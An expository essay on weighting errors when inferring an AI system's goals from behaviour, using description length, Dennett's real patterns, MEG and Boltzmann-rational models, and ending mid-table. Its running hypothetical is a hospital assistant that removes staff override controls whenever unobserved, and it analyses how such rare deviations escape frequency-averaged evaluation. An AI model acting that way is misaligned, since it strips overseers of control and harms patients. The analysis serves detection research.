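# Frequency or Stakes: How to Weight Errors When Judging an AI System's Goals

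## What does it mean to judge an AI system's goals by compression?

Goal attribution means explaining what a system does, and predicting what it will do next, by supposing that it is trying to bring something about. Researchers attribute goals to AI systems partly because much of the concern about advanced AI is about what such systems will pursue. A claim about what a system is trying to bring about is a *goal hypothesis*, and the usual way to judge one is by how much of the system's recorded behaviour it predicts correctly. Information theory makes this test exact. The better a hypothesis predicts a record, the fewer bits one needs to write the record down with its help, so one can rank goal hypotheses by how far they compress behaviour.

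Suppose an AI assistant manages a hospital's computer systems. It does thousands of routine tasks a week, such as resetting passwords and scheduling backups, and apart from occasional mistakes it does what the staff ask. A few times a year, a task gives it the chance to remove the staff's power to override it while nobody is watching, and it does so each time. Every task is a *decision point*, a situation in which the system chooses among actions and rival goal hypotheses may predict different choices. The *plain hypothesis* is that the assistant pursues the hospital's goals everywhere, with some random error. The *conditional hypothesis* adds an exception, that the assistant pursues something else under one rare condition. The two may make identical predictions for a month of logs and differ on only a handful of entries in a year, but those entries matter most to the patients.

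How a test counts bits determines whether it can tell such hypotheses apart and whether it gives the difference the weight it deserves.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goal attribution from behaviour. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what those beliefs and desires make sensible. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares this with two other ways of predicting. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what a thing's parts do when they work properly. If someone throws a brick at a man, the intentional stance makes it easy to predict that he will duck. Predicting this from the physical stance would require tracing photons from the brick to his eye and chemical signals from the eye to the muscles,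 which nobody can do.

Dennett's more elaborate example is a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single fixed rule. In principle, one can arrange the cells into a general-purpose computer, which can play chess. An observer who knows only the rule can forecast the grid perfectly, but must calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the computer plays chess need only work out White's best move. This second observer will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may break the machine. Even a good forecaster of chess players can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. Dennett thinks the enormous reduction in calculation justifies these errors.

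Dennett locates the pattern that makes such prediction possible in the behaviour itself. Anyone who takes the right stance can see it, and it may be there whatever the inner workings look like. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, held instead that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences written in an inner language. On Dennett's view a goal is as real as the pattern, so he needs to explain when a pattern is real.

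### The bar-code frames

Dennett illustrates this with six pictures of dots, which he calls frames. The same program printed them all. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white and so on, which makes five black bars across the picture. The program also added a different amount of random noise to some frames than to others. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and the bars are still easy to see. Frame D is nearly perfect. Frame F has so much noise that the bars can't be seen, and the reader has to trust Dennett that the program included them.

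Dennett then asks how many bits it would take to send one of these frames to somebody else. The crudest method, the *bit map*, reports every dot in turn (black, white, white) and needs 900 bits for 900 dots. It is wasteful, but it can transmit any picture, even one with no order in it. The alternative is to describe the bars once and then list the dots that do not fit. This takes far fewer than 900 bits for frame D, but slightly more than 900 for frame F because there are so many exceptions to list. Dennett borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A *real pattern*, by contrast, exists in the data if some description is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

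Dennett argues that a name counts as a description of a frame only within a general system that could have named any frame, so one can't compress a frame just by calling it F and sending that letter. There are so many possible 900-dot frames that a name in such a system takes 900 bits in the worst case. Likewise, "It pursues goal G" is a short hypothesis only if the language used to state it could also have expressed the rival goals, and was not set up to give the favoured goal its shortest word.

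By this report's own arithmetic, identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits. A frame with nine wrong dots therefore needs about 90 bits to list its exceptions, plus a few dozen to describe the bars. That is far less than the 900 bits needed to record every dot, so the pattern easily passes Dennett's test. But if 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, frame A has 225 exceptions, and their addresses alone take 2,250 bits. By that count the bars in frame A are not a real pattern, although anyone can see them. The count is misleading because listing addresses is an inefficient way to encode so many errors. Dennett's test requires only that *some* shorter description exist, and a more efficient encoding of the errors provides one for frame A.

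How one treats the errors is, for Dennett, partly a matter of interest. Sometimes people want every exception on record. Sometimes they want to know only that the picture is a bar code with 25% noise, and sometimes they ignore the noise altogether. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects many misses and allows for them in the odds he accepts. Brown has found some further order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so that his pattern is more complicated and his error rate lower, perhaps 5%. Brown claims that his pattern is the more real of the two. Jones answers that he makes his bets faster and is getting just as rich. Dennett declines to pick a winner: both patterns are real, and the choice between them may turn on how hard each is to compute and, he adds, on how dangerous errors are. (Later in the paper he lets the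 same two men disagree about whether a woman named Ella will kill herself.)

The plain hypothesis about the hospital assistant is like Jones's pattern. It is short, and it allows for *noise*, which is behaviour that a hypothesis leaves unexplained and attributes to error. The conditional hypothesis is like Brown's pattern because it explains a few of the lines that the plain one treats as noise.

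### Bits for the hypothesis and bits for the data

The modern form of Dennett's test splits the message in two. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, write the total as

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has the model. This total is the *description length*. The model compresses the data if the total is smaller than L(D), the cost of the data with no model at all. In the frames, M is the sentence about ten black and ten white dots, and L(D | M) is the cost of the exceptions. For the hospital assistant, M is a goal hypothesis and D is the log of what the assistant did.

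L(D | M) follows from the rule that an event to which the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode. For example, heads and tails each have probability 1/2 when a fair coin is tossed, and one binary digit is enough to record the result. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, so recording which one occurred takes three digits. An outcome with probability 1/8 therefore takes three bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one more.

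When some outcomes are more likely than others, the common ones should get the shorter codewords. Suppose four events have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and we write them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average message is then 1.75 digits long, whereas a code that gave every event the same length would need two digits. The codewords cannot all be short. If the receiver is to read the digits in a continuous stream, no codeword may be the beginning of another, so once 0 stands for the first event, every other codeword has to start with 1, and half the available room is gone. A codeword of k digits uses up 1/2^k of the room, and these shares cannot add up to more than one. This is the Kraft–McMillan inequality, from which Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, conclude that a set of code lengths amounts to a probability budget. The code that is shortest on average gives each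 event a share of the room equal to its probability p, so the event's codeword length is again −log2 p.

The rule gives fractional code lengths for a biased coin. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads takes 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, for an average of 0.47 bits per toss. A message can't contain a fraction of a digit, but arithmetic coding encodes a long series as a whole, and Qin and Zhang put its overhead at less than two bits for the entire message. A hundred tosses of this coin therefore take about 47 bits. Someone who believes the coin is fair needs 100 bits, and someone who believes it favours tails nine to one needs about 300, so a confident but mistaken hypothesis can compress worse than no hypothesis. Statisticians call −log p the *log loss* of a prediction. It is also the length of a code, so scoring a hypothesis by the log loss of its predictions is the same as scoring it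 by compression.

The rule also makes it possible to compress frame A. Instead of sending addresses, the model gives each dot a 3/4 probability of matching the colour in the bar pattern. A dot that matches then takes 0.42 bits, and one that doesn't takes two. With 675 matching dots and 225 that don't match, the total is about 730 bits, which leaves about 170 bits for describing the bars before the total reaches 900. At 50% noise, every dot takes one bit, so the dots alone need 900 bits and describing the bars only adds to the length. Dennett reports the same result for frame F.

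A record can be compressed by finding patterns in its notation or in the things it describes. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but the stenographer has found order only in the notation and could not predict where Venus will be next month. A log of an AI system's actions can also shrink because of its notation, for instance when every entry starts with the same date format. A goal hypothesis is therefore supported only by the part of the compression that comes from predicting the system's choices.

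### Why the average counts situations by how often they occur

Nothing so far says how much any one decision should count, and it may look as if the method has no view on the matter. It does have one, and it comes from the adding up. Each decision in the log contributes its own −log2 p, so a kind of situation that arises a thousand times contributes a thousand terms, and a kind that arises once contributes one. Divide by the number of decisions and the average code length is

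Σ f(s) × ℓ(s)

with f(s) for the share of decisions that are of kind s, and ℓ(s) for the average bits that the hypothesis spends on a decision of that kind. Qin and Zhang define their own measure in this way, as an expected code length over the distribution of tasks. They use it to measure how capable an AI system is, with its tools and search included, and have nothing to say about its goals, but the mathematics is the same.

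An invented example shows how compression weights common and rare errors. A system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are routine and ten are of some rare kind. Hypothesis A assigns a probability of about 93% to whatever the system does each time, so encoding the decisions takes 0.1 bits each, or 100 bits in total. Hypothesis B assigns about 97% to what the system does in the routine decisions, which takes 0.05 bits each, or 49.5 bits. In the rare decisions, it assigns a probability of only one in 32 to what the system does, which takes five bits each, or 50 bits. B's total is 99.5 bits, so it scores half a bit better than A, even though it would mislead anyone who relied on it for any of the ten rare decisions.

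The ten decisions would add 50 bits to B's total whether they concerned the typeface of a newsletter or the power supply of an intensive care ward. Queloz and Beckmann do include an adjustable weight in their formula, a factor λ on L(M), but it sets how much simplicity counts against fit and has nothing to do with consequences. They also point out that the aim is to shorten the description of *future* data, though only past data are available. If the rare condition has not yet come up, it is absent from the log, and a hypothesis that is wrong about it gains no extra bits, however large the error.

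*Frequency-weighted evaluation* means judging a goal hypothesis by its average error over behaviour as it occurs. *Stakes-weighted evaluation* instead counts errors in proportion to their consequences, which requires specifying who is affected. The *agent's stakes* in an action are how much the system gains or loses, judged by the goal that the hypothesis ascribes to it. The *human stakes* are how much the action harms or benefits people. These stakes can differ. For example, a mistyped drug order may endanger a patient but make no difference to an assistant whose hidden goal is to keep control of the servers.

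### What good prediction establishes about language models

Several philosophers have recently applied this approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though without computing code lengths. Most start from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour, but they disagree about how strongly successful prediction supports the claim that a system has goals.

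In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald discuss *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On their account, a good explanation is accurate, powerful (it makes predictions in a wide array of circumstances that one can specify independently) and tractable (its predictions are easy to derive). Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to fall lacks power, because there is no independent way to specify when the apple wants to fall. By contrast, a language model told that Lu is a professor of French history will output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain this output from the model's training data and internal weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes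 Lu is a professor and has some general beliefs about professors. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They do not claim that interpretationism is true, and they add that having such states would not require consciousness.

Lederman and Mahowald's account allows for some error. People shiver and make slips of the tongue, and nobody concludes that they have no desires. A model may likewise contradict itself now and then, and Lederman and Mahowald think the importance of the inconsistency depends on how prevalent and how deep it is. Prevalence is a frequency, so by that standard the plain hypothesis about the hospital assistant does very well. It is accurate on all but a handful of decisions, and it is also simpler to use than its rival. The criterion of power might count against it, because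 the rare condition is a circumstance that one can specify. But Lederman and Mahowald require only that a hypothesis do sufficiently well on the three criteria taken together, perhaps by comparison with alternatives, and they give no rule for how heavily to weigh a failure in one kind of circumstance.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). On the interpretationist view they describe, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Their best evidence for such beliefs and desires comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools. These agents break a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it and try again when a test fails. As evidence on the other side, they note that a user's prompt supplies the goal, that the agents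 usually start each session with no memory of the last, and that several layers of training and instruction shape their behaviour without any clear order of priority. They consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in the wording of a question can change what the model does. They discuss two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs. They leave the question open and ask for more research on how behaviour holds up under different prompts.

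The second reply concerns a system that appears to have many goals but has one, whereas the hospital assistant appears to have one goal but has a second under a rare condition. Rephrasing a question is enough to reveal the kind of instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein, but it doesn't reveal the assistant's second goal. The assistant could pass for a very stable agent in any study that never produced the rare condition.

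Other philosophers would rather not infer goals at all. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) largely set aside whether language models have mental states. They want researchers to study what the systems do across many contexts, varying the prompts, the available tools, the length of the preceding conversation and the training. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models about matters such as a ban on single-use plastics and observed which utensils the models chose. After the models read about or debated the topic, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think researchers can report such a result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

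Friedman and Duede's standard of evidence is the *severe test*, one that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They accept that this limits what anyone can conclude, because behaviour in one context need not carry over to another, and they regard the limit as a merit of the approach. A year of well-handled password resets at the hospital is not a severe test of the plain hypothesis, since the assistant would have handled them just as well if the conditional hypothesis were true. A severe test would have to put the assistant where it could remove the staff's override and had no reason to think anyone was watching.

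## How many bits does a rare deviation cost?

Suppose the hospital assistant's log for one year holds 1,000,000 decisions, each a choice between an option that serves the hospital and one that doesn't. The assistant takes the wrong option 1% of the time, at random. The rare condition (C) arises five times, and each time the assistant takes the harmful option and removes the staff's override. An ordinary error does one unit of harm (somebody has to redo a password reset), and a deviation at C does a million units. These figures are invented, and they are round to make the arithmetic easy to check.

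With no hypothesis, a two-way decision takes one bit to record, so the log takes 1,000,000 bits. The plain hypothesis gives the right option a probability of 99%, so a right decision takes 0.0145 bits and a wrong one takes 6.64. The average is 0.081 bits per decision, or about 81,000 bits for the year. The plain hypothesis saves about 919,000 bits.

To the plain hypothesis, the five deviations are five more random errors at 6.64 bits each. The conditional hypothesis gives the harmful option a probability of 99% whenever C holds, so it needs only 0.0145 bits for each. The difference per deviation is log2(0.99/0.01), or log2 99, and for all five it is

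5 × log2 99 ≈ 33 bits

That is 0.004% of what the plain hypothesis saves.

Ranking the errors by human stakes reverses the order. The five deviations at C make up about one in 2,000 errors but do 5,000,000 units of harm, which is 99.8% of the total. The 10,000 ordinary errors together do 10,000 units.

### A small share can be strong evidence

The log provides 33 bits in favour of the conditional hypothesis, which must be weighed against the length of its extra clause. The 919,000 bits that both hypotheses save cancel in this comparison, because the hypotheses agree about every decision outside C. The figure of 0.004% compares the 33 bits with those shared bits, so it doesn't show that the log contains almost no evidence of the exception.

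Suppose the clause takes 20 bits: 10 to pick one condition out of about a thousand that the language can express, and 10 to pick one alternative aim out of another thousand. The conditional hypothesis then gives the shorter description by 13 bits. If a hypothesis that takes L bits to state starts with a probability proportional to 2^−L, each bit of advantage doubles the odds, so 13 bits make them about 9,000 to 1. Three deviations would not quite have offset the clause's 20 bits. Four would have made the odds about 90 to 1.

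The amount of routine work in the log does not affect these odds. If the log held only 10,000 decisions, with the same error rate and the same five deviations, the 33 bits would be 0.36% of the saving instead of 0.004%, and the odds would still be 9,000 to 1.

We can reach nearly the same figure without using codes. If the plain hypothesis is true, the chance that all five decisions at C go wrong is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But an analyst who tries enough conditions will find one where every decision went wrong by chance. Twenty bits can specify about a million clauses, and even if each were a separate opportunity for such a fluke, the chance of finding one would be about one in 10,000. The length of the clause thus corrects for the number of exceptions an analyst could have proposed, but only if the language was settled before anyone read the log, as Dennett's rule about names requires.

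If C did not arise during the year, the conditional hypothesis is behind by 20 bits, which is odds of about a million to one against it. The whole gap comes from the clause, so the odds would be the same whether the assistant would never touch the override or had not had the chance.

### How noise elsewhere weakens the evidence

The 33 bits also depend on how often the assistant errs in its ordinary work, and we can calculate the effect with the error model in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper turns Dennett's stances into a calculation that compares two descriptions of a system. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* acts to maximise a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the agent. Orseau and colleagues give each description a prior probability of one half, and average over many candidate devices for the first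 and many candidate goals for the second. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour.

Their agents make mistakes. With probability 1 − ε an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal, and with probability ε it takes one of the others. The observer does not know ε, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. When each decision has two options and one of them is best, the probability of a particular record of T decisions with k errors works out as

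1 / [(T + 1) × (T choose k)]

where "T choose k" is the number of ways to place k errors among T decisions. In bits, this means log2(T + 1) to state how many errors there were, and log2(T choose k) to state where they fell.

If the assistant makes no ordinary errors, the five deviations raise k from 0 to 5 and add about 93 bits. If it makes 10,000, they raise k from 10,000 to 10,005 and add only 33 bits, the same as before, because an error is less surprising when errors are common. Each deviation also raises the estimate of ε, which makes the next one slightly less surprising. In the record with no ordinary errors, the first deviation adds 19.9 bits and the fifth adds 17.6. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, again with a clause of 20 bits.

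| Ordinary error rate | Cost of the five deviations | Share of the total saving | Odds on the conditional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 bits | 0.009% | 8 × 10^21 to 1 in favour |
| 0.1% | 50 bits | 0.005% | 950 million to 1 in favour |
| 1% | 33 bits | 0.004% | 9,000 to 1 in favour |
| 10% | 16 bits | 0.003% | 18 to 1 against |
| 25% | 8 bits | 0.004% | 4,300 to 1 against |

The share hardly changes, but the odds go from overwhelming support to strong opposition. At a 10% error rate, the evidence still favours the plain hypothesis even though the assistant removes the override at every opportunity. So a system that is careless in its routine work gives an observer less evidence of an exception than a careful one does, even though both behave identically at C and do the same damage. This assumes that ε is the same at every decision. A model in which serious mistakes are less likely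 than minor ones would give different figures.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are its four possible goals. The devices react only to the last move and to whatever is in front of the triangle, which still allows about 10^14 different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description needed 26 bits and the agent description 54 (converted here from natural logarithms). When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was shorter, at 16 bits against 26. The agent description was also shorter, at 104 bits against 121, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a goal hypothesis can still give the shorter description when the behaviour is quite inefficient. A hundred random moves took 204 bits as a device and 208 as an agent. Listing a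 hundred four-way moves takes 200 bits, so neither description compressed the random moves, which had no pattern to capture.

In the test closest to the hospital case, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. With a single fixed goal, the agent description needed 133 bits and lost to the device description, which needed 93. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, which reduced the agent description to 44 bits. On this account, a system can change its goal and still count as an agent, provided it does so rarely.

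However, this way of handling rare changes would not reveal the assistant's exception. Each switch takes about log2(t + 1) bits, plus the bits needed to name the new goal, and late in a log of a million decisions that is roughly 20 bits. The assistant would have to switch away from the hospital's goal at each C and back afterwards. Ten switches would take about 200 bits and save only 33, so treating the deviations as noise takes fewer bits. At a 1% error rate, a switch and its reversal save bits overall only if the assistant stays with the other goal for about seven decisions in a row. A conditional clause, by contrast, has to be stated only once, however often C recurs.

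### What the average does to the example

Later work has mostly measured how strongly a system pursues a goal, using an average over its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Given a utility function, they find the most random behaviour that reaches each level of success a system could achieve on it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the degree of competence. They then keep the model behaviour that best predicts the real system. MEG is the average log-probability that this model assigns to the system's actions, minus the average log-probability from guessing at random.

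Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, equally often. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50, while assigning 50% to each direction gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG (a nat is 1.44 bits). A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

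For two-way decisions with equal utility at stake, MEG equals the saving calculated above. The hospital's goal scores 0.91917 bits per decision with the five deviations, and would score 0.91921 if the assistant behaved at C as it does elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to know how far a system can be said to pursue a goal at all, and 0.91917 out of a possible 1 is a fair answer. But the per-decision score is of little use for choosing between two goals that differ only at C, unless one multiplies the scores by a million and compares the results.

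MEG can also take the best score over a class of utility functions. The conditional goal would then score highest, by 0.00003 bits per decision, because the definition does not penalize complexity, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a penalty. It can score highest only if the class contains utility functions that depend on who holds the override and whether anyone is watching. An evaluator who did not think to record those facts could not state the conditional goal.

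The MEG experiments varied how often a system erred but not where. They took the best policy for reaching a goal square in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge, and replaced between 10% and 90% of its moves with random ones. MEG fell towards zero as the randomness grew, as it should. The experiments then enlarged the goal to as many as four squares. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best score over all utility functions stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal better than the one it was built for. This is also a reason for caution about the conditional hypothesis, because a more specific goal may fit behaviour better without being the goal that produced it.

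A rare decision can move the average a great deal if it changes what happens afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores because a difference in the first state leads them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. If the assistant had used its freedom from the override to do its daily work differently, thousands of later entries would have changed. In the example, those entries stay the same, which makes the exception much harder to find.

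Averages over language models' behaviour can also hide a pattern in the errors. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square, and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door, 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When there was a key but no door, so the key was useless, 97.2% were. The two averages are close, but in the second task 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance, so the 75% overstates how strongly the key attracted the model. Even so, an evaluator who treated the 2.8% of non-optimal moves as random noise would have missed the pattern.

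Another test by Arghal and colleagues offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. Compared with the same grids without the key, the share of optimal moves was slightly higher (76.0% versus 74.3%), but the share of runs that reached the goal, which was the result that mattered, was lower (71.4% versus 75.5%).

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes separating patterned from unpatterned error by splitting a model's error into squared bias, which is large when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which is large when its choices are inconsistent. Failures that come mainly from bias look like misalignment, and those that come mainly from variance look like industrial accidents. The assistant's deviations at C are pure bias, and its ordinary errors are nearly all variance. The split is sound at each decision, but the overall result depends on how the errors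 are weighted. An unweighted sum across decisions is 99% variance, which makes the assistant appear accident-prone, but the sum is 99.8% bias when each error is weighted by the harm it does.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead scores a policy as a whole, meaning a list with one action for every state the system could be in. The score is the probability of getting that policy by picking a goal at random and acting almost optimally for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking actions at random. Each state counts once in the list, however seldom the system visits it. If the assistant's work falls into 1,000 kinds of situation and C is one of them, C makes up a thousandth of the list, 200 times its share of the log. But somebody has to decide what counts as one kind of situation, and splitting password resets by department would reduce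 the weight of C even if the assistant stayed the same. Calculating the score also requires knowing what the system does at C, which the log shows only if C has come up. Xu and Rivera tested the idea mainly in invented worlds of ten states, where the full list is easy to write down.

The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) averages rewards instead of log-probabilities. It divides a system's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it could have achieved with full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on building towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Most models scored below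 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job.

In this measure, the reward determines how much a rare decision counts. If the assistant loses one point for every wrong decision, and could in principle have avoided them all, it scores 0.98. If it loses points in proportion to harm, it scores −0.67, because an assistant that tossed a coin at each decision would have removed the override only two or three times out of five. Both scores are correct. The second is a reasonable judgment of how well the assistant served the hospital, but a badly misleading prediction of what it will do next, since it takes the right option 99 times in 100.

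### How long is the clause, really?

The odds of 9,000 to 1 came from a margin of 13 bits, which assumed that the clause takes 20 bits. If the language can name a million conditions and a million aims instead of a thousand of each, the clause takes 40 bits, and the odds favor the plain hypothesis by about 115 to 1. In ordinary text, at eight bits per character, the words "unless unobserved" take 136 bits, and 21 deviations at C would be needed to outweigh them.

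Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that problems of this sort undermine the whole project of measuring goal-directedness. They ask how one could tell a system directed at some goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a system directed at the same goal with a condition added, such as winning it in under a certain time. The plain and conditional hypotheses differ in just this way. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a system whose parameters are very close to optimal for a goal may be very far from it in ways that matter to people. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system and are not objective. The arithmetic partly supports them. The verdict does depend on the choice of language when there are five deviations, but fifty deviations are worth 331 bits, and the plain hypothesis would then come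 out ahead only in a very awkward language.

Ignoring description length would be worse. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that for any system that behaves deterministically, some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment makes its behaviour the single best choice. (The proof is in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).) One such combination is always available but useless, because it has the system believe that it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for attempts like that of Orseau and colleagues to tell agents from other things by their behaviour, and they admit that their own framework gives no way to tell which attribution is better. Counting description length easily handles the useless goal, since a goal that spells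 out every decision is as long as the bit map and therefore saves no bits.

But the preference for short descriptions is an added assumption. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the hypothesis that doing so is its goal. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Excluding such cases requires a principle such as Occam's razor, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

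The standard reply is that changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if one adds an interpreter. As the record grows, the evidence exceeds this constant. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that the observer's initial bias fades quickly with the length of the trajectory. But it fades slowly for a rare exception, because only the decisions at C distinguish the two hypotheses. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, exceeding the constant requires about 150 deviations, which at the assistant's rate means 30 million decisions, or thirty years of hospital work.

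Other measures of simplicity change the calculation again. Orseau and colleagues consider a measure for devices that counts computing time as well as length. Because this raises the complexity of devices, they suggest counting goals at twice their length to keep the comparison even. Under that rule the 20-bit clause counts as 40 bits, and the conditional hypothesis loses. Xu and Rivera call a goal simple if it rewards few states, so in their toy worlds an exception is simple when it adds only one rewarded state, even if it would sound contrived in English.

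All these rules are guesses about which systems are likely to exist. For an AI system, we can ask that more directly by looking at how it was trained. Training adjusted the assistant's network until it did well on the training examples. If C was not among them, training put no direct pressure on the assistant's behaviour there, which depends on how the network generalises from the other cases. Networks don't necessarily generalise in the way that is shortest to state. Xu and Rivera cite a result by Rahaman and colleagues that deep learning is biased towards "low-frequency" functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. ("Frequency" here does not mean how often a case arises.) Xu and Rivera read this as evidence against a network that can change its behaviour arbitrarily to suit an internal goal. If they are right, a sharp exception at C is less likely than its 20 bits imply.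 But if training had rewarded the assistant for gaining control whenever the checks were off, the exception would be an ordinary product of training, however long its description.

So if we know something about how a system was trained, it is better to start from that than from a count of bits. If one assistant in a hundred trained this way had the exception, the conditional hypothesis would start 6.6 bits behind instead of 20. One deviation would then bring the odds to even, and all five would bring them to about 96 million to 1 in its favor. If the rate were one in a trillion, the odds after five deviations would still be about 100 to 1 against it. We can't determine from the assistant's log which rate is right.

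## Is a deviation better evidence when more is at stake for the agent?

So far every mistake has counted equally. At a 1% error rate, a botched password reset and the removal of the staff's override each count 6.64 bits against the plain hypothesis. Using the same error rate for both is odd if the system supposedly wants what the hospital wants. A nurse who cares about her patients is far less likely to switch off the wrong ventilator than to forget to order printer paper, because she takes more care when more depends on it. If the assistant is like her, chance explains the deviations at C much less well than it explains the ordinary errors.

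### The Boltzmann model of error

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, which is another name for its utility function, from its behaviour. Real agents make mistakes, so the inference needs a rule for how likely each mistake is. One of the most common, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Ramachandran and Amir used in 2007. It makes the probability of an action proportional to

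exp(β × Q)

where Q is the value of the action to the agent, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines Q as the return the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts optimally from then on, so Q covers later consequences as well as immediate ones.

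Suppose β is 1 and the agent has two options. If the worse one forgoes one unit of value, the agent takes it 27% of the time. Recording that mistake takes 1.9 bits, against 0.45 for the right choice, a difference of 1.4 bits. If the worse option forgoes 20 units, the agent takes it about once in 485 million times, and the mistake costs 29 bits more than the right choice. The extra cost is always

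β × (value forgone) / ln 2

or 1.44 bits per unit when β is 1. Under the rule that Orseau and colleagues use, by contrast, an agent errs with the same probability whatever it stands to lose, so both mistakes would cost the same.

Because the extra bits are proportional to the loss, twenty mistakes of one unit add as many bits as one mistake of 20 units. But the twenty small mistakes are less surprising, because an agent with β = 1 is expected to make about twenty of them in every 74 decisions with one unit at stake. The hypothesis assigns almost no probability to the 20-unit mistake.

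*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by supposing that the agent settles for a result that is, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. Many patterns of choice fit this description, and the Boltzmann pattern is the most random of them. The model behaviour in MEG has the same justification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mentions another justification, in which β reflects the energy an agent can spend on finding out which actions are good. It also lists successful uses of the model, such as explaining how people bet and what they look at in advertisements.

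*Walking the Values* mentions one of the other error models available to IRL researchers, which assumes that an agent behaves rationally except for sparse deviations. An analyst who applied this model to the hospital assistant would have largely assumed from the start that the five bad decisions in a million were errors rather than evidence of the assistant's goals, because they are so rare.

### What this does to the plain hypothesis

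The earlier calculations found that careless routine work makes an exception harder to detect, but this effect is much smaller under the Boltzmann model. The table compares how strongly one deviation that forgoes 20 units counts against the proposed goal at different ordinary error rates. Each ordinary error is assumed to forgo one unit, and β is calculated from the ordinary error rate.

| Ordinary error rate | Same price for every mistake | Boltzmann model |
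|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 133 bits |
| 10% | 3.2 bits | 63 bits |
| 25% | 1.6 bits | 32 bits |

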